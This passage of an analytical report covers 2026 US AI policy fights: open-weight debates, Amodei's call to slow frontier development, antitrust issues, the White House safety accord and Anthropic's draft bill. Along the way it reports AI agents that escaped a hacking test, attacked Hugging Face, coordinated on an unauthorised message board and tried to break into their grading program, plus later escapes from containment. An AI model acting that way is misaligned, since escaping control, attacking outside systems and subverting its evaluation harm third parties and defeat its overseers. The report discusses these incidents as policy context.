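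Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that curbs on Chinese AI risked "regulatory capture" and concentrated power. Mint's columnist pointed out that this position also protected Meta's work on open-weight models, and found the warning ironic from a man whose platforms reach roughly 3.5 billion people a day. Zuckerberg himself had asked Congress for regulation in 2019 and 2021, when critics accused him of trying to cement Facebook's dominance.

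The signatories may still be right, and the same test applies to Anthropic. Anthropic opposed a ban that would have shielded it from a cheaper competitor, which is some evidence of sincerity. But it gave up less than it might seem, because controls on chips and distillation, if they worked, would also hold back Moonshot. They would do so without taking models away from American start-ups, many of which are Anthropic's customers.

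### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He had already cited Kimi K3 as a warning of what would happen if America adopted approval requirements that China ignored. After Anthropic declined to sign the letter, he said the industry needed to watch the company "like a hawk".

The argument resumed in mid-August on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei responded on X on 15 August without addressing Baker's claim. He rejected what he called a false choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He wrote that fair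 institutions can also spread power, as courts do when they protect people who would fare badly under mob justice. He said Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped their smaller competitors.

The exemptions in SB 53 and the framework support him on small firms. He also described lighter tests for models behind the frontier, which would help challengers more. But the framework sets the same duties for every developer it covers, so Congress would have to add the lighter tests.

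Sacks replied that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait a long time for approval while China carried on without the delay. He also criticised a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body, which Amodei had endorsed. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called the self-regulatory part "a total fig leaf" because the body would answer to the government.

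Sacks's prediction of a queue applies more to Hassabis's plan than to Anthropic's framework. Under the framework, evaluators review a company's reports regularly, and the agency intervenes only after specific failures. A developer could release a model and publish its test results on the same day. But in a July post, Amodei asked for tests before release, and Anthropic admits that there aren't yet enough mature independent evaluators. If a law required every covered model to pass before launch, the shortage could cause the delays Sacks predicted.

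In Fortune, Kahn defended regulation by pointing to restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them, even though a sandwich shop there has long faced more rules than an AI lab. He conceded that chains comply more easily than family businesses, but thought food safety laws still left the public better off. The comparison shows that rules and competition can coexist. It applies less well to an industry with only a few leading firms, where losing one competitor matters far more than losing one restaurant.

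On 21 August Sacks made a stronger argument, warning that voluntary standards could become law and that regulators might then hold open and closed models to the same requirements, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Open models can't be monitored centrally or withdrawn, so they could fail those requirements and be "shut off". Anthropic's framework does propose the same standards for equally capable models, to protect against favouritism, but this could put open-weight developers at a disadvantage.

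Anthropic has no complete answer on China either. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised a separate letter about pacing, which Amodei and other AI company employees had signed, calling it incoherent to seek worldwide cooperation on slowing AI while trying to deny China chips. The objection also applies to testing. Rivals sometimes agree on narrow dangers while competing on everything else, so China might join, but American developers might have to follow the rules for years before it did.

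### What has changed since 2023

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal mainly threatened open models that nobody had built yet. By 2026, open-weight models were close to the frontier, and many American businesses, especially start-ups, already depended on them. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The government had also just switched off two commercial models with an unpublished letter, which made fears of arbitrary restrictions more credible.

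The opposition had also changed. In 2023 it came mainly from programmers, free-market groups and a few prominent scientists. In 2026 it included most of the largest technology companies, among them OpenAI, which had been the target of the earlier anger.

The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the most isolated AI leader but also the world's most valuable start-up, with business customers still paying premium prices. Its annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, while the dispute continued. Growth that fast could hide some lost business, but companies turning to open-weight models had other reasons, such as lower prices and more control over their systems. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that restrictions by both Anthropic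 and the government were speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure their own access to AI. Those restrictions would have worried customers even if Anthropic had never asked for a law.

Partners disagreed with Anthropic in public, as Amazon did by signing the letter, but none is known to have ended its relationship with the company over open weights.

If anything, policy moved towards Anthropic's position. In his August post, Amodei welcomed reports that the administration would test frontier and near-frontier open models before release. Before the midterm elections, senior senators from both parties were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cited Reuters. Anthropic deserves little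 of the credit, since Mythos and Kimi K3 had alarmed officials more than any proposal could. But the open-weight camp's hostility didn't stop lawmakers from taking up the idea, and Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill.

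## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies, including his own, had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. This was a broader request than the power to block unsafe models, which senators were still negotiating. A company that says it wants to slow down, unlike one that only asks for a law, is also describing its own plans, so competitors, investors and governments all have a reason to work out whether it means it.

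### The employees' letter

The idea had become public six weeks earlier, in late July, when 1,171 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They said society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and outside checks can keep up.

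The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed a year before, helped organise the letter.

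Signing the letter didn't require anyone to give anything up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought it was useful for creating common knowledge. Researchers at one company might privately have wanted a slowdown without knowing whether their competitors' researchers did too. After the letter they knew, and knew that the others knew. That helps if companies would slow down once they trusted each other to do the same, but not if a company would rather keep going while the others slow down.

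OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) moved the date for slowing AI development up to the present. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

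*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how roughly 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet.

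He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety. His plan had three steps.

| Step | What would happen | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get permanent, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine training | One company's |
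| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Competitors', with government support |
| Global coordination | Democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify compliance | China's above all |

Holland & Knight suggests the second step could work through checkpoints. For example, a model that showed a certain level of hacking skill would have to pass specified safety tests before the company developed it further.

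Anthropic immediately committed on its own to the first step, admitting evaluators with an employee's access. This is a credible signal, because such evaluators can find lapses that a careless company would want to hide. But their role, as Amodei described it, is to verify and report. Admitting them does not slow development, so the step Anthropic committed to alone was the one that least weakened its position against competitors.

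### How others replied

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*. He later added that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from their misuse but would not address Amodei's main worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test and most ran on an unreleased model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay and linked it to his proposed standards body, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026).

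Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. Jensen Huang had more to lose than any of the others, since Nvidia sells chips and a slower industry would need fewer of them. His name is on the safety accord that followed later that month, which doesn't limit the pace of development.

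President Trump rejected the idea and called the notion of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that he also asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump suspected a conspiracy, though a request that risky would normally count as a sign of sincerity. People who already distrust a speaker may take an apparent sacrifice as proof of a hidden motive.

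David Sacks argued that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called talk of an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

### Why a company might refuse to slow down alone

An example with invented figures helps to judge Sacks's argument. Suppose companies A and B share a market equally, and each earns $10 billion a year as long as they develop AI at the same speed. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other and earns $5 billion, while the other earns $14 billion. Fast development also risks an accident that would hurt them both. The expected cost to each is $4 billion a year if both continue at full speed, $2 billion if one does, and nothing if neither does. Their annual profits after that cost, in billions of dollars and with A's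 first, are as follows.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A continues** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B slows, A earns 12 by continuing and 10 by slowing. If B continues, A earns 6 by continuing and 3 by slowing. A therefore earns more by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and earn 6 each. If both had slowed, they would have earned 10 each, because neither would have lost customers to a faster competitor. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the industry similarly when he signed the July letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

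Now add a law that fines a company F for continuing at full speed, and let p be the chance that inspectors catch it. The expected penalty is pF, and slowing becomes the better choice when

12 − pF < 10, so pF > 2 (if the other company slows)

6 − pF < 3, so pF > 3 (if the other company continues).

Once the expected penalty passes $3 billion, both companies slow down without having to trust each other. Between $2 billion and $3 billion, each slows only if it expects the other to. The fine would need to exceed $6 billion if inspectors catch half of all violations, but only about $3.3 billion if they catch 90 percent. Embedded evaluators could therefore contribute to a slowdown by catching more violations, even though they don't slow anything themselves. Penalties on the scale of SB 53's, at most $1 million per violation, would not change either company's decision.

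Moral concern can make a company slow down, just as a fine can. If A's leaders would give up more than $3 billion a year to avoid endangering the public, they will slow down alone. If they would give up between $2 billion and $3 billion, they will slow down only if B does. Sacks's argument is therefore weaker than it seems, because a company that refuses to slow down alone may still sincerely want everyone to slow down, and would keep an agreement to do so.

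The example doesn't help Amodei's case either, because calling for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether a company has a conscience. A company without one also prefers 10 to 6, so it would make the same call and then cheat if nobody was checking.

Sacks also had a real example on his side, because OpenAI had slowed down without an agreement or a law. After the Hugging Face incident it paused part of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, for a time, according to Holland & Knight. In late September its agents escaped again and it paused training a second time, according to a headline in Fortune. But a pause to repair a fault costs a company much less than a year at reduced speed, and customers may even reward the pause.

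The two-company example leaves out developers the law can't reach. If a Chinese developer keeps going while A and B slow down, they lose customers to it, and the $10 billion they expected from slowing together shrinks. This possibility underlies Trump's objection that "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's answer was to combine the slowdown with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

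### Sincerity, a lead or weakness

Readers disagreed about whether Amodei's essay was sincere. The case for sincerity is that he had warned of these dangers for years and continued after the White House attacked him for it. He also attributed his change in position to the Hugging Face incident, which others can check because outside evaluators investigated it.

The essay can also look like an attempt to protect a lead, since a joint slowdown tends to keep companies in their current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Amodei strengthened this criticism by writing that pacing could work "without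 sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That would have reassured investors and officials, but a smaller competitor would object to the plan because it preserves those advantages.

Chinese state media treated the call as a sign of weakness in the face of Chinese competition, and the Global Times dismissed it as a Cold War playbook. A company may also want a slowdown because it can't afford the next model, can't control the current one or is losing staff. Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026)).

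Weakness is the least convincing explanation for Anthropic, whose revenue was growing quickly. It fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and Altman told Fortune on the day of the essay that the company would not go public in 2026.

Sincerity is harder to distinguish from a wish to hold a lead, and Amodei could have both motives. One way to check is to ask whether the proposed limits would restrict challengers as much as the leader. The lighter tests that Amodei suggested in August for models behind the frontier would help challengers catch up, but a limit on the total rate of progress could still stop them from overtaking the leader.

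### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. Holland & Knight explains that the outcome depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. If its only purpose is to restrict output, the court condemns it without considering any benefits, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

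A good motive may not protect the companies under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The law firm Holland & Knight considers it risky for AI companies to say "We will collectively slow capability development", and much safer to promise joint safety research with each company setting its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had created a problem for themselves by using the first kind of language.

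Other lawyers disagreed. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. An agreed safety standard for AI could likewise become a ceiling if companies promised not to exceed it.

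Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Such conversations probably don't need a waiver, but neither Lehane nor Altman explained how competitors could lawfully agree to limit the speed of AI development, which is the harder part of Amodei's second step.

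Officials from both parties opposed an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

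They had in mind a 2014 policy in which the two agencies said companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. AI companies could probably share jailbreaks and incident reports on the same basis. But the policy did not cover output or release dates, so it offers little protection for an agreed slowdown. Companies could once have consulted the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* found no replacement by July 2026. New guidance would help only partly, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

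On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They cited the employees' letter as an earlier stage of the alleged plan.

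The case looks difficult to win. American courts require evidence of an agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. The subscribers would also have to show that they got a worse product, which is harder because Musk was saying that research would probably continue as before. But the suit is one of the few costs in this history that came directly from a company's call for restraint, since the complaint rests on the essay and the replies to it. The suit did not come from asking for regulation. The plaintiffs said they had no objection to companies lobbying for a law or even for an exemption, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together. They also did not object to a company slowing down by itself.

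Asking for the exemption may have hurt Anthropic more than the lawsuit did, because it revived the accusation of regulatory capture. A waiver is unnecessary if a law slows every company, and without such a law it would leave the companies to police each other. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes as broad. It went well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. That day Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

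### The fall in chip shares

The PHLX semiconductor index fell 5.9 percent after the essay, its worst session since July. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, fell about 10.7 percent. Scott (2026), in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*, presents these falls as a sharp reaction to the three chief executives' statements.

The essay could plausibly have lowered share prices, because a slower industry would buy fewer chips, but how much of the fall it caused is much less certain. Scott also reports that analysts blamed rising bond yields and uncertainty over the midterm elections. Higher yields tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including most companies that depend on AI. SoftBank's shares might have dropped even if Amodei had written nothing, because SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors and the news that OpenAI would not go public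 in 2026 came out at about the same time.

Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors don't seem to have expected the industry to slow down. If a real slowdown would cut chip shares by 30 percent (an invented figure), a 5.9 percent fall would mean that investors raised their estimate of its probability by about 20 percentage points.

Any losses the essay caused investors fell on chipmakers and their shareholders. Anthropic did not bear them directly because it had no publicly traded shares, but it also had to address pacing with investors in its prospectus.

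### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Musk signed, along with Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks that they accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems
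- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

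Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. They do overlap, but a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits once a year, while Amodei had asked for permanent access. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the two-company example, the accord might raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its promises, but it includes no promise to slow down and no fines. It gave Trump a reason not to legislate, since he could say the companies understood they had to "self-police" (Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*).

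By December the companies had gone different distances.

| Company | Response to the essay | Known steps besides signing the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the slowdown | Began work with embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Promised embedded evaluators; paused training twice after its agents escaped |
| Google | Hassabis agreed | Discussed safety with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| xAI | Musk agreed, but doubted that research would slow | None announced |
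| Meta | Zuckerberg did not endorse it | Disclosed an incident in which a model got out of its test environment |

Nvidia, the sixth signatory, had formed a coalition in July to build AI safety and cybersecurity tools. In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start on Amodei's third step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still thought stopping or pausing development was neither possible nor desirable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models that autumn, including OpenAI's Astra. These releases are consistent with the essay, since Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies slowed down, because nobody knows how fast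 they would have gone otherwise.

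## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the reaction of safety advocates

In October 2026, about five weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, Politico reported on a draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic was showing to a few congressional offices. The draft did not limit the pace of AI development. Anthropic said the draft put its June framework into legislative language, but safety advocates who had often supported the company attacked it as too weak.

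### What the draft would do

Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most of this resembles SB 53, but the draft goes further on outside evaluators and on the power to stop a model.

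Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. That condition stops a company from paying for a particular finding, but a strict evaluator could still lose its next contract. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

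To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The bill would bar every other federal agency or official from suspending one. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

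Those numbers come from SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters a company must plan for. The draft also uses them to determine when the government may step in, so a high threshold matters much more. Mother Jones objected that the government could not use this power against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud.

Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed caused harm on this scale. The power might still have applied to some of these incidents, because it depends on the size of the risk rather than the damage already done. The Commerce Department could have argued that the agents that attacked Hugging Face posed such a risk, but it would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

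### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill is the obvious standard for judging Anthropic's draft because the two share much of their structure.

| Issue | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
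|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
| Payment of evaluators | By the developer, whatever they find | Developer hires them; the department sets conflict-of-interest rules |
| Deadline to report an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Sources of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes a model commits without human oversight |
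| Who can stop a model | A judge, at the department's request | The Commerce Secretary |
| Other federal agencies | Barred from suspending a model | Barred from acting on the same kind of risk, as is the president |
| Power to write detailed rules | Almost none | Broad, with a yearly review |
| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides new duties in the same areas |

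A bipartisan bill therefore already contained several of the features that drew criticism in October, including the threshold, the bar on other agencies and much of the preemption. The two bills differ most in who can stop a model and how fast.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without warning the developer if there was no time. The developer could demand a hearing within the department. The order would lapse after at most 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order lasting 90 days, which the department could renew. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

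Anthropic had reason to worry about this power. A hostile official could use it to repeat the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5, and a new shutdown could end before any judge reviewed it. The official would at least have to explain the order to Congress and show the company the evidence at a hearing, neither of which the June letter required.

The FRONTIER Act is more lenient than Anthropic's June proposals on some points. Its continuing assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, while Anthropic's June framework would apply to a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue. Anthropic also proposed in June that fines rise with a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is $1 million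 per violation per day, about half a percent of what Anthropic was earning each day in August.

### The objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, wrote that reading the draft made him "viscerally angry" at several points. He thought passing it would leave the public less protected against catastrophes than existing law does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected this and other reactions.

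Calvin objected most to the combination of two provisions. One seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model, which would leave that power with the federal government alone. The other made the federal power very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would give the department's judgement no special weight. The court would also have to consider how a restriction might hurt the developer, but the bill didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

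Eight states were suing OpenAI and asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the draft correctly, its provision on states could have prevented a state court from enforcing such an order. The FRONTIER Act would probably have left more of that power in place, because it lets states keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers.

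Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz objected to the timing as well as the text. He had warned that opponents of state laws would try to pass a weak federal bill before a new Congress arrived in January, and Anthropic was offering one. He concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

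Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had lost his primary in June, judged the draft by a condition Anthropic had set that month, that a federal law should override state laws only if it was at least as strict as the framework. He considered the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state law, for example on how quickly developers must report incidents. This is the hardest objection for Anthropic to answer because it rests on Anthropic's own condition. The draft also required prior court approval, which the framework had mentioned only as a limit Congress might choose.

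Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing more than other frontier labs had. He preferred some of the draft's provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, particularly those requiring evaluators to work continuously and those covering what evaluators may see. But he found the draft much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also thought that new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because politicians had become more willing to regulate since July.

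Bullock also criticised the lack of licences for evaluators, arguing that without them evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding audit. The June framework had proposed to limit this by having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had gone further in 2023, when he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of licensed private regulators. The Foundation for American Innovation noted their proposal in its case for the FRONTIER Act.

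### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded soon after the leak, and thezvi published his reply with Mowshowitz's objections. Cimino said members of Congress had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether ideas as new as pacing could become law.

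He conceded most on preemption, promising to rewrite the clause to match the June framework. The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He maintained that the draft already left child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. He also argued that some preemption was necessary because some members of Congress would hesitate to vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained.

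He conceded less on blocking models. He compared the proposed procedure to emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals, and said that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody could ever use the power. Mowshowitz replied that a court can act against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer. He added that AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

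Cimino also answered the charge that Anthropic had learned nothing from the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a model that a lab was using only internally, which Mowshowitz conceded was a big improvement. It would also require a report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems. Anthropic's June framework had counted a loss of control as a critical incident only if it caused death or injury. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have met any of the draft's thresholds, but by Cimino's account OpenAI would have had to report it.

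### A compromise, or protection from enforcement

If Anthropic wrote the draft as a compromise, its concessions should be those needed to win votes. Preemption fits that explanation because Republicans controlled Congress, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had accepted preemption in the same areas, and many technology companies wanted it.

The need for bipartisan support explains the draft's weak blocking power less well. Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House were already sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary act without a judge, so Anthropic did not need to leave that power out to find support from both parties there. Six sponsors aren't a majority, and the bill was still in committee, but the politics were moving towards stronger rules. Semafor had reported that the Republican senator Ted Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Democrat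 Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, while progressives prepared stricter proposals.

Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put that Senate agreement on hold. Even if the report is true, it doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic could have objected that the bill was too weak.

The draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, which makes it look more like protection from enforcement. Bullock pointed out that these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. After the supply-chain designation and the June shutdown, Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will.

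The commercial stakes were large. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a 45-day order that stopped all its sales would cost

65 × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $8 billion.

An order against one model would cost Anthropic less, because customers could use older models. Even so, with billions of dollars at stake, the company had a financial reason to want a judge involved, apart from any concern about fairness.

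Two clauses in the draft bill suggest that Anthropic had a broader wish to avoid being stopped, because fear of abuse by the White House would not explain them. One would prevent state courts from suspending models, although the states had not retaliated against the company. The other would have courts weigh the developer's losses more explicitly than the public's. The clause on states was probably deliberate, since Anthropic had earlier taken the view that blocking models should be a federal power, though its head of state policy called the matter an evolving conversation.

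Cimino said that the draft would not replace export controls, which the government had used against Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection in such cases, because they could sue over an order that officials issued under another law but based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably have copied that clause. Fear of a hostile administration explains most of the draft, and the hope of getting a bill passed explains the preemption. Neither justifies the restriction on state courts, so the promised rewrite is an important test of what Anthropic wants.

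### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training a model, and not to release it, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum. Advocates might have worried less about a weak bill if the commitment had still been in force.

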